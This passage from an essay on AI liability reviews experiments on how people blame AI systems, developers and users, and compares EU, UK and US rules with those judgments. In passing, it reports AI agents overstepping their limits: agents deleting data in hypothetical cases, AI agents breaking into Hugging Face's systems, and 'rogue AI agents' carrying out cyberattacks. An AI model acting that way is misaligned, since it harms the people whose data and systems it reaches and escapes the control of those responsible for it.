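Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans how much punishment an offender deserved, on a scale from 0 to 3, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a medical or military offence by an AI program, a robot or a human, who was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants wanted to punish machines (1.42 on average), but considerably less than they wanted to punish humans for the same act (2.41). They assigned slightly more punishment to autonomous offenders than to supervised ones.

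But the same participants doubted that punishing a machine would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they tended to disagree that it would serve as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which machines would need in order to pay damages. They thought punishment might serve only to reform machines, which they believed could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). Yet participants who held this belief more strongly wanted no more punishment than the rest, while those who expected punishment to deter or to serve as retribution did want more.

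These results do not clearly show a firm public demand for punishing machines. The researchers raised the idea themselves, and some participants may have chosen a middling score without feeling strongly about it. Someone who thinks punishing an AI system would be pointless may not think less of a court for refusing to do it, and Lima and colleagues did not ask participants about this.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed the research on this question in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and found very little. They worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the public remain unsatisfied whether the law punishes the AI system, a human in its place, or no one. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, the accounting firm's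 client might win $100,000 from the developer and still feel that the wrong party had paid.

That remains a conjecture, but one experiment in their review suggests that people may be more vengeful towards machines than they admit in surveys. In 2004, Ferdig and Mishra had a computer program offer participants an unfair split of a shared sum. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. The stakes were small, and nobody suffered real harm.

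In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested Danaher's idea in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a scenario from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot drops a bomb on soldiers who are surrendering. Some participants read about an experienced human pilot and others about an AI pilot that could make its own decisions. In a 2023 draft of the study, which had 307 participants, Kneer and Christen report that people were quite willing to hold the AI pilot morally responsible and partly excused the general who had sent it. They also question part of Danaher's psychological account, since many experiments suggest that people punish for the social good it does and not only because offenders deserve it. The scenario involves a deliberate war crime, though, and people might find it much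 easier to think of a machine as a wrongdoer when it has chosen to kill than when it has deleted an archive.

### Does blaming the machine excuse the people?

If blame for the machine adds to blame for the people behind it, lawmakers can mostly ignore it. Making a company pay won't offend anyone who still holds it fully responsible, whatever they think of its software. But if blaming the machine takes blame away from the company, making the company pay may look unfair.

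Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found little sign of such a trade-off. In three studies, 1,153 people were given stories in which an AI system rejected a job applicant or wrongly sent a hospital patient to the back of the queue. They rated from 0 to 6 how much they blamed the system, its developer and its "user", meaning the firm or hospital that deployed it. They blamed the developer and the user heavily. Blame rose most for the developer when the system's explanation was openly discriminatory, and for the hospital when the patient died. Discrimination did not change blame for the AI system, and a death changed it only slightly.

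Blame did depend on whether participants thought that a machine could be blamed at all. Lima and colleagues sorted people's written explanations and found 417 that stressed the machine's part in the decision and 174 that rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Other things being equal, participants who gave the first kind of explanation blamed the system nearly two points more on the seven-point scale, and those who gave the second kind blamed it more than one point less. People who stressed the machine's part also blamed the developer slightly more than others did, perhaps because some of them regarded the developer and the system as much the same thing.

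Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reached a different result by making 180 participants divide 100% of the responsibility for each incident among the AI system, its programmers, the company and the government. The incidents were based on real events, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. Each extra point participants gave the AI system on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind it had went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the system and 3 fewer for the company. The programmers' and government's shares did not change significantly.

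The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. When shares must add up to 100%, any share given to the machine reduces what is left for others. Courts that divide damages by fault also require shares to total 100%, so Joo's method is closer to what a jury does. People who see a mind in software may also differ from other people in many ways, and the first study cannot separate those differences from the effect of seeing a mind.

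Joo then tested this by varying how the system was described. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, presented as a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes hiking and coffee, and they saw more of a mind in it. Overall, Joo concludes that seeing a mind in AI increases blame for it. Danaher had warned that companies might design robots to attract blame that belongs to the manufacturer. Giving a product a name and a personality may be an inexpensive way to shift blame, whether or not the company intends it.

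### Where the machine's share goes

Verdict forms give jurors no way to assign blame to the machine itself. Nguyen and colleagues, whose 199 mock jurors appeared in the previous section, designed their experiment to test what happens when jurors want to blame it anyway. Three of their four stories, described earlier, involve deleted business data, a cloned voice and a weight-loss plan. The fourth involves an author's unpublished novel. In each story, a victim loses $100,000 and sues both a person who used the system and the company that built and ran it. The researchers call this company the deployer, but its role matches the developer's in the accounting firm's case.

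The jurors divided the fault twice, first with the AI system as one of the parties they could assign fault to and then without it. They could see their earlier answers, so forgetting can explain few of the changes.

In the first phase, 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one of their two stories. Jurors blamed it more often when the company's system had helped cause the harm, in about 40% of answers about the novel and 37% of those about the lost data. When it had not, they blamed it in 16% of answers about the scam and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Some jurors treated the system as independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data and the company none, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company allowed it to.

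Joo's link between blaming an AI and seeing a mind in it was weak here. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used in daily life could plan or feel were barely more likely to blame the AI in the story. However, the jurors were asked about the minds of everyday systems rather than the ones on trial, which may have hidden a connection.

The researchers use the term "blame leakage" to mean that fault first assigned to the AI system ends up with the user or the victim. They measured it against two assumptions about where that fault would otherwise have gone. The stricter one is that the company should take all of it, as an employer answers for an employee or a manufacturer for its product. On this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

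The other measure assumes that jurors simply remove the AI system and scale everyone else up in proportion, which is also how American courts usually deal with the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Blame then leaked in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two jurors had put all the fault on the AI system, leaving nothing to scale up.)

Three jurors who judged the story about the novel show how much this matters. The author emails the novel to friends, one of whom is an editor. The editor uploads it to an AI system for comments, the company trains the system on it, and strangers extract long passages and post them online. The author loses a $100,000 book deal. All three first gave 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system. With the system excluded, they divided the fault as follows, assuming that the author bears their own share of the loss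 and each defendant pays only its own:

| New shares (author / company / editor) | Author bears | Company pays | Editor pays | Author collects | Author collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $12,000 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

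The juror who chose 10/55/35 gave the company all of the AI system's share, so there was no leakage on either measure. The one who chose 12/47/41 scaled up the other shares, which counts as leakage only if the company should have taken all of the AI system's share. Compared with the first juror's split, this costs the author $2,000 and the editor $6,000. The juror who chose 25/30/45 changed their mind about how much the people were at fault. The company's share fell below its original 40%, although there was more fault to divide. The author collects $15,000 less than with the first juror, or $25,000 less if the editor cannot pay.

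Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This rule lets a victim collect the whole award from any one liable party, so the author could collect $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the company alone. It would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when blame shifts to the victim.

How common leakage is depends on which measure is fairer. The 73% figure rests on a legal and moral assumption that the researchers do not fully endorse, and the comparison with an employee would not work in England if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about vicarious liability. The 27% figure is safer evidence that removing the machine changes how people judge the rest. But these 26 answers are only about 7% of the usable ones, because most jurors never blamed the system. The jurors also had at least a bachelor's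 degree, had just learned to look for a lack of reasonable care, and decided alone. People without that training might blame a machine more often, and jurors who deliberate together might correct one another.

The researchers compare leakage with Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone". The term, taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, describes a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The hospital nurse who could only step in when necessary would be an example. The two ideas overlap because users were assigned more fault in 48 of the 71 answers where blame leaked on the stricter measure.

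But victims gained fault in 40 of them, and a victim may not have operated anything. The author of the novel never used the AI system. At the accounting firm, the agent's blame would most obviously shift to the employee who typed the instruction, but it could also shift to the client. A juror who isn't allowed to blame the agent could decide that the client should have kept its own copy of the archive.

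## Where liability rules part from public judgment

The second premise is that some liability rules place the cost of an AI accident on someone other than the party people blame. The experiments on blame give a rough idea of who that party is. Participants mostly blamed whoever had done something wrong. They also blamed companies heavily, and blamed the developer about as much as the deployer.

Comparing real rules with these results takes some guesswork, because participants in the experiments did not judge the rules themselves. Several of the rules have also not taken effect yet, so courts have not interpreted them.

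### What polls show

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults about AI between 24 and 27 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

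None of the reported results is about who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Someone can distrust the heads of AI companies and still think an accounting firm should pay for its own employee's mistake. Hou and colleagues also found that greater alarm about AI hardly changed whom people held responsible. Discussing the Quinnipiac results, Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. People with that worry may want the law to go after users before companies.

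In a 2023 survey by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, the closest thing to a poll on who should pay, people expected developers to pay more than users. This suggests that the public would most easily accept rules that make developers pay.

### Rules that make the developer answer

The most important rule of this kind is the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

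A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. If a product is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, the victim need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it. This presumption fits the finding by Stojilović and colleagues that people are more suspicious of a self-driving car when they know less about the crash.

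The accounting firm's client would probably get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, which rules out companies, and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. A self-employed plumber could claim in principle, but the plumber's business records are professional data. Even a private person whose tax records disappeared might fail, because the firm was using those records in its work.

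Now suppose the same agent deletes twenty years of family videos from a private person's home computer. If a court finds the agent defective, the developer pays. If a visiting technician typed the vague instruction, the developer still owes the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the technician. But if the owner typed the instruction, the court can reduce or refuse the award. A user's mistake can therefore reduce the victim's compensation only when the user is the victim or someone the victim is legally responsible for.

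A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers would try it in cases like Danaher's example, where a system learns to behave in ways its makers never expected. People may not accept this defence, since Carro and Lagnado's participants seemed to expect a company to know what its product can do.

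The directive applies less to deployers. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer, but one that only sets up an agent badly does not. Victims of a badly set-up agent have to sue the deployer under other national law, usually for negligence. People blame deployers about as much as developers, so the directive covers only part of what they would want, although it still allows those other claims.

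The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility in the same direction by protecting the person in the driving seat. Its "user-in-charge" is someone who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. That person does not commit an offence arising from how the vehicle drives. The protection can continue after they take over if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier and they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

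Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives instead of the user, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains. The user's legal protection ends if the vehicle has prompted them to take over and the time allowed for doing so has run out. It also does not cover tolls, a vehicle they leave badly parked, or driving in places where the feature is not authorised because they tampered with the equipment.

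This immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under the separate Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The immunity was not yet in force when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, and an official copy from that August still lists it as a future provision.

People would probably accept holding a company responsible for the vehicle, but some may object to excusing its occupant. A user-in-charge could have stepped in, as could the nurse whom participants in the Utrecht experiment did not excuse. Zhai and colleagues found that people assigned extra responsibility even to passengers in driverless taxis. If a self-driving car kills a cyclist while the person in the driving seat is reading, some people will want that person prosecuted.

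Because this is criminal law, Robinson and Darley's theory applies to it more directly than to any other rule discussed here. But the clash is probably small, since Awad and colleagues' national sample blamed the human barely more than the machine. The researchers did not ask whether anyone should be prosecuted, so the public could still want punishment more strongly than this result suggests.

### Rules that divide the cost or leave it with the operator

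Where no special rule exists, the usual rule is negligence, and the official digest of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) describes it as existing law in the state. A doctor who relies on a bad AI diagnosis, or an employee who gives an AI agent a careless instruction, can be liable under the same rule as someone who makes a similar mistake without AI.

Negligence matches the public's habit of looking for wrongdoing, but it does not hold a user liable who took reasonable care, and people still blame such users somewhat. They may not want those users to pay, though, so they might not be very surprised if a court ordered no payment.

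American rules for converting shares of fault into damages can produce larger clashes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, a rich defendant who is also 1% at fault, and a poorer one who is 98% at fault. If each defendant pays only its own share, the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under contributory negligence, which a few states still use, the victim gets nothing.

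Other states allow a victim to recover something only if their share of fault is below a limit, often 50%. In Nguyen and colleagues' lost-data story, about a third of the mock jurors' answers put the victim's share between 50% and 70%. A juror who chose 50% presumably thought the victim should bear half the loss, but under a 50% limit the victim would bear all of it.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that includes its own rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers. The new law covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, loans or medical care. It does not cover the agent that deleted the client's archive. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document what their tools are for and where they fail, while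 deployers must tell people when they use such tools and explain unfavorable decisions to them. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The law changes how liability works in suits under existing anti-discrimination laws, but it does not create a new right to sue. The bill's text from early May and a later law-firm summary on Mondaq describe the same liability terms. Courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

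Suppose a developer sells software for ranking job applicants, and a landlord uses it to reject tenants unlawfully. Under Colorado's law, the landlord is liable and the developer is not. Most people would probably agree, unless the developer knew that landlords were using the software this way and did nothing. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily for ignoring a known danger, even though a user had ordered the crime. The rule does not remove a developer's liability under other state laws, which might still cover such a case.

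Dividing damages by fault is probably closer to public intuition than making one company pay for everything. But mock jurors did not agree well on percentages, so two similar cases could still produce quite different awards. Colorado also avoids one form of blame leakage, because its courts divide fault among companies and the law gives the courts no new power to assign a share to the person discriminated against.

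There is no need to choose between developer and deployer when one company is both. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary answered yes and falsely linked the publisher to disreputable companies, a connection that none of the cited web pages made.

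The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages because the publisher had not requested them. German courts can order someone to stop this kind of harm without finding them at fault. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the liability theory as very unusual.

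The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because its software had evaluated and rewritten what it found, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges replied that a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if readers could learn the truth inside. They added that someone harmed by an invented claim cannot sue the linked websites, which never made the claim. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

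None of the blame experiments described earlier tested a false summary. But Google both built and deployed the system, so people would blame Google whether they blame the builder or the deployer. Any clash is therefore about the reason for the ruling. Many people may think the software made a mistake that Google failed to catch, whereas the court treated Google as the speaker.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) defends a broader version of the court's approach. He argues that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for a human employee doing the same job, since otherwise it could avoid liability by replacing its staff with software. He cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its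 own actions.

California has gone further and banned that kind of argument. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, which many jurors may hear as much the same as saying that the agent acted on its own.

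Under the ban, the victim must still prove a case against a person or company, and defendants can still present evidence about how much fault other parties bear, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The quarter of answers in Nguyen and colleagues' study that gave the AI system some fault would have to change, but most people would not notice a conflict.

### Rules that leave more of the cost with the victim

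Other rules and proposals reduce what companies owe. The best-known American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Schneier argues that AI summaries are different because the software rewrites the material, as a newspaper would, instead of passing it on. If an American court disagreed, Google could escape liability for a summary like the one in Munich.

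Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would give an AI developer immunity from civil suits over errors its system makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the system works and where it fails. The developer would lose immunity if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct.

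If the employee at the accounting firm were a licensed accountant, a client might therefore have a claim against the accountant or the firm but not the developer. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that many people would object, because participants blamed the user less when the story included a careless developer. Under the exception for recklessness, a developer that ignored test results might lose its immunity, but one that was only careless might keep it.

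The federal government has also preferred voluntary promises to new rules. According to Claims Journal, President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 that AI companies had agreed to police their own safety through measures such as outside assessments of their models. The agreement leaves existing liability law in place, but it relies on the industry leaders whom 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they did not trust.

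The next day, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses those models, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. This argument is about deterrence, but criminal liability would also condemn the people and companies convicted. Much would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that a user knew about the danger. The public would probably support convicting someone who ordered a theft, but might be uneasy about convicting someone who only asked an agent to make money.

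European lawmakers are arguing about the gap left when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence cases easier to win by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, and by presuming in some cases that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. It would not have introduced strict liability. Without the directive, many victims have to prove carelessness under national rules that vary between countries.

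The gap matters most for harm to businesses. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company cannot claim under the new product liability directive, whatever software caused its loss. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm.

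On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Parts of that law are not yet in force.

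Van Sparrentak's comparison to an exploding phone charger is probably close to how most people think about a product that injures someone at home. It works less well for the accounting firm, because the firm's employee gave the agent an instruction, and an owner's instructions play no part when a charger explodes.

### The rules side by side

The table compares each rule with the public's likely judgment. For most of the rules, this judgment is inferred from experiments about other situations.

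| Rule | Who pays or answers | Whom people blame | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive, private victims | Manufacturer, with no proof of carelessness | Developer and deployer about equally | Small, with a bad setup left to other law |
| Same directive, companies and professional data | Nobody under the directive | The companies behind the system | Too lenient |
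| UK immunity for the person in the driving seat | The company responsible for the vehicle | Mainly companies, and the occupant somewhat | Slightly lenient on the occupant |
| US joint and several liability | Any liable defendant, up to the whole award | Each party for its own share | Harsh on a defendant with a small share |
| US limits on victims' own fault | The victim, above the limit | The victim only in part | Harsh on the victim |
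| Colorado's 2026 law | Developer and deployer by relative fault | Both | Small, sometimes lenient on developers |
| Munich ruling on AI summaries | Google, which must stop but pays no damages | Probably Google | Small, mainly about the reason |
| California's ban on blaming the AI | Whoever is at fault under ordinary law | Mostly people and companies, sometimes the AI | Small |
| RISE Act (proposed) | The professional, or their employer | The professional and a careless developer | Lenient on the developer |
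| EU law without the AI Liability Directive | Whoever the victim can prove careless | The companies behind the system | Lenient where proof is hard |
| Senate proposal | Makers and users, including criminally | Depends on what each did | Possibly harsh on careful users |

### Three kinds of gap

Critics of strict rules often worry that liability will fall on someone people excuse. This seems a minor problem for large developers, because people expect them to pay. The EU directive could still seem unfair to a small developer that had tested its product thoroughly. The gap between law and public judgment is much larger when a defendant who is 1% at fault has to pay $99,000, and it could be larger still if that defendant were a single employee. It is also much larger when a victim loses a whole award because of a small mistake. American courts could produce both results without any new law on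 AI.

The gap is also large when the law excuses a party that people blame. The accounting firm's client has no claim under the EU directive even if the agent was badly designed. Under the RISE Act, a professional could be solely liable to the victim even if the developer was careless. The UK's protection for people in the driving seat departs less from public judgment, because a company is still responsible for the car. Few AI rules now in force excuse a blamed developer completely, since the victim can usually still sue for negligence. But that is little help to a victim who cannot find out how the agent worked or afford an expert to explain it.

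The most common gap may be that the party people blame does pay, but not for the reason they blame it. Under the EU directive, a developer that ignored safety warnings is liable for a defect on the same terms as one that did everything it could. A client who wanted a judge to call the developer reckless gets compensation but no such finding. In Munich, a court ordered Google to stop repeating a false claim because the claim counted as Google's own, and the judges did not need to decide whether Google had been careless. People who care mainly about who pays will hardly notice this. It could matter more to people who care about condemnation, which moral credibility depends on, but none of these experiments tested whether the court's reason affects how fair a payment seems.

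Most of the large gaps therefore come from exclusions, proposals and old rules for dividing damages, and in several of them the law is too lenient on companies. A developer that owes nothing cannot refuse to pay, so if lenient rules do weaken compliance, they are more likely to do so among victims, jurors and members of the public who think the developer should have paid.

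## Experiments on unjust laws and willingness to obey

The third premise is that when the law clashes with public judgment, people become less willing to obey, and either ignore the unpopular rule or lose respect for the law in general.

Surveys have often found that people break the laws they disagree with. Herbert Jacob interviewed 176 people in Evanston, Illinois, for a study published in 1980, which Robinson and colleagues summarise. Among people who thought the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit was right, 62% said they kept to it, compared with 10% of those who thought it was wrong. For the ban on marijuana, the figures were 85% and 36%. Surveys like this can't show whether the disagreement or the disobedience came first, because people who enjoy driving fast may talk themselves into thinking the limit is wrong.

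Most of the experiments look for a general loss of respect for the law, which matters more to Robinson and Darley's theory. Researchers show some people an unjust law or verdict and others a fairer one, then ask everyone about breaking other rules or give them a chance to break one.

### Eight petty offences

Nadler, in *Flouting the Law* (2005), looked for a general loss of respect for the law among 98 American undergraduates. Each student read six newspaper stories. Three covered laws that let the government seize property, a proposed change to income tax for the middle class, and a proposal to let landlords search tenants' homes without a warrant. The other three had nothing to do with law. One group read versions of the legal stories that stressed the benefits, and the other read versions that stressed the harm to ordinary people's money or privacy.

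A different experimenter then brought a new consent form for what looked like a separate study. Students rated from 0% to 100% how likely they were to commit eight offences: driving drunk, parking illegally, not paying tax, copying software, eating something in a grocery store without paying, speeding, drinking under age, and taking office supplies home.

Overall, students who had read about the unjust laws were more willing to break the law, by 0.41 standard deviations. A difference of that size would put about 66% of them above the average student in the other group, compared with 50% if the stories had made no difference. Taken separately, only the answers about software differed by a statistically significant amount, though those about parking, the grocery store and office supplies came close. The answers about drunk driving, speeding and under-age drinking differed in the same direction,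 but the differences could be due to chance. The two groups gave much the same answers about tax.

When Nadler tried out the stories on 88 other students, they rated the unjust versions 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 9 and the "just" versions only 5.05, which is almost exactly neutral.

This experiment is closer to AI liability than most of the later ones, because none of the three laws set a criminal sentence. But all three let someone take money, property or privacy from people who may have done nothing wrong, and students could easily imagine this happening to them. Fewer people would react that way to a rule about which company pays for a deleted archive.

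### Jurors who had just read about an injustice

People who tell a researcher they might speed may not actually do it. To get closer to real behaviour, Nadler asked 228 other students to act as jurors. They first watched a television report about David Cash, an 18-year-old who saw his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino bathroom and walked away. The friend raped and murdered her. The students then read an invented follow-up, in which Cash either went to prison for a year or received no punishment.

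Next, in what seemed to be another study, participants judged a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping cart. He had two earlier convictions, so a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The judge instructed jurors to apply the law however they felt about it, so any juror who chose "not guilty" was refusing to apply it, which lawyers call nullification.

The story about Cash made no overall difference. Of the students who read that he went free, 43% chose "not guilty", compared with 41% of those who read that he went to prison. But men and women reacted in opposite ways. Women defied the judge more often when Cash had gone free (46% against 32%), as the theory predicts, while men did so more often when he had gone to prison (57% against 38%). Nadler suggests that men who saw the courts do right by a female victim may have felt freer to bend the rules, but she says the difference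 needs more study. Nadler (2000), in *The Effects of Perceived Injustice on Deference to the Law*, had already found that the effect on mock jurors depended on group identity when a case drew attention to race and gender.

She then repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, whose average age was 37, and this time men and women reacted alike. Of those who read that Cash went free, 39% chose "not guilty", compared with 16% of those who read that he went to prison and 24% of a third group that read nothing about him. Neither 39% nor 16% differed significantly from 24%, so injustice may have made people more defiant, justice may have made them less so, or both.

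Robinson and colleagues doubt that this experiment measured respect for the law, although its result supports their theory. Participants who read that Cash went free also rated the homeless man as less guilty, so the story may have changed their idea of how bad an act must be to count as a crime. After reading that a man went unpunished for doing nothing to save a child, they may have found it hard to imprison another man for life over a shopping cart. Similarly, a juror who knows that a developer escaped liability in one AI case might go easier on an employee in the next without losing respect for the courts.

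### Pens and coin tosses

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, gave 137 students a real chance to misbehave. The students first stated their views on abortion. A week later, they read a newspaper article in which a jury either convicted or acquitted a doctor on trial for an illegal late-term abortion. Each student used a pen the researchers had provided and was supposed to leave it in a box on the way out. The researchers had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who had kept one.

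Among students who supported legal abortion out of moral conviction, 25% kept the pen after reading that the jury convicted the doctor, and none did after reading that it acquitted him. Among students without that moral conviction, 4% kept the pen after reading of the guilty verdict and 15% after reading of the acquittal.

The percentages are based on very few people. They match the published test statistics only if three of 12 committed students kept their pens after the conviction, compared with one of 28 others. Only 11 pens went missing in the whole experiment. The results for the less committed students are also odd, because they kept more pens after the acquittal than after the conviction, even though they thought the acquittal was fairer. The researchers left out 20 students with strong convictions against abortion because there were too few to compare, so the experiment can't show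 whether an acquittal would have had the same effect on them.

The experiment also bears on Tyler and Robinson's disagreement over whether fair procedure can make up for a bad result. Some students read that the jury was stacked against the doctor and that the judge blocked the doctor's closing statement. They noticed the unfairness, but it had no significant effect on whether they accepted the verdict or kept the pen. This supports Robinson's view, at least for people with strong moral convictions, but few people are likely to feel as strongly about who should pay for lost business records.

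In a second study, 108 adults wrote about a time when someone's immoral act made them angry, a time when they were angry because they couldn't get something done, or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result. Reporting tails let them earn up to $2 extra in a quiz. Tails was reported by 76% of those who wrote about an immoral act, 63% of those who wrote about not getting something done, and 61% of those who wrote about a Tuesday. Only the 76% was significantly above the 50% expected if everyone reported honestly. But each group had only about 25 to 43 people, so the differences between them could easily be chance.

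Mullen and Nadler offer two main explanations for their results. People may see an authority that reaches an immoral outcome as less legitimate and feel less bound by its rules, or a reminder that others behave badly may make bad behaviour seem normal. The second explanation doesn't involve the law, and it fits the coin-toss study better because participants remembered a person's misconduct, not a court's. If it is right, news about a reckless AI company could make people slightly less honest even if the courts made the company pay in full.

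### How far sentences depart from public judgment

Robinson and colleagues first measured how far American criminal law departed from public judgment. They asked 317 adults from across the country to rank 24 cases by how blameworthy the offender was. Half the cases were ordinary, ranging from an innocent mix-up over an umbrella to a planned murder. The others were based on real prosecutions under strict modern rules, such as long mandatory sentences for a third offence.

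Participants agreed strongly about the ordinary offences, and their rankings scored 0.86 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The score was lower, at 0.52, for the other cases, which included drug offences, offenders with mental illness and a breach of import rules. AI accidents are probably more like the second group.

Participants then chose a sentence for each offender. In the cases under the strict rules, their sentences were on average 20 years shorter than the real ones. One man had received a life sentence for a petty fraud involving an air conditioner because of his earlier offences, and participants gave him about three years. Another had received 40 to 60 years, under a rule of strict criminal liability, for sex with a girl he reasonably believed was old enough to consent. Participants gave him about three years too. For ordinary offences,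 they often wanted two or three times the usual sentence, so they were not lenient in general.

The researchers also describe an Ohio survey in which 88% of respondents supported life sentences for a third serious offence. When the same people read about a particular offender who would qualify, only 17% chose a life sentence. Polls on AI liability could mislead in the same way, because people who want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause might still think a particular award unfair.

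### Seven unjust sentences

To test whether such clashes reduce obedience, the researchers first asked 59 people eight questions about the law. Participants then read seven real cases, five with sentences that were far too harsh and two with no sentence. In one, a man received eight years in prison for importing seafood in plastic containers instead of cardboard. In another, a serial rapist avoided jail because his father was a diplomat. For each case, participants chose a sentence, saw the real one, and worked out the difference. They then answered the eight questions again as if they lived in a country whose courts had decided all seven cases.

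The researchers repeated the study with 207 new people, randomly split into two groups. One group read the same seven cases, and the other read seven cases with sentences close to what most people wanted. Everyone answered the questions only once. The table shows average agreement with each statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

| Statement | First study, before | First study, after | Second study, fairer cases | Second study, unjust cases |
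|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life sentence means the crime was terrible | 6.46 | 5.14 | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| A ban on false online comments means they are wrong | 6.14 | 5.76 | 5.38 | 5.59 |
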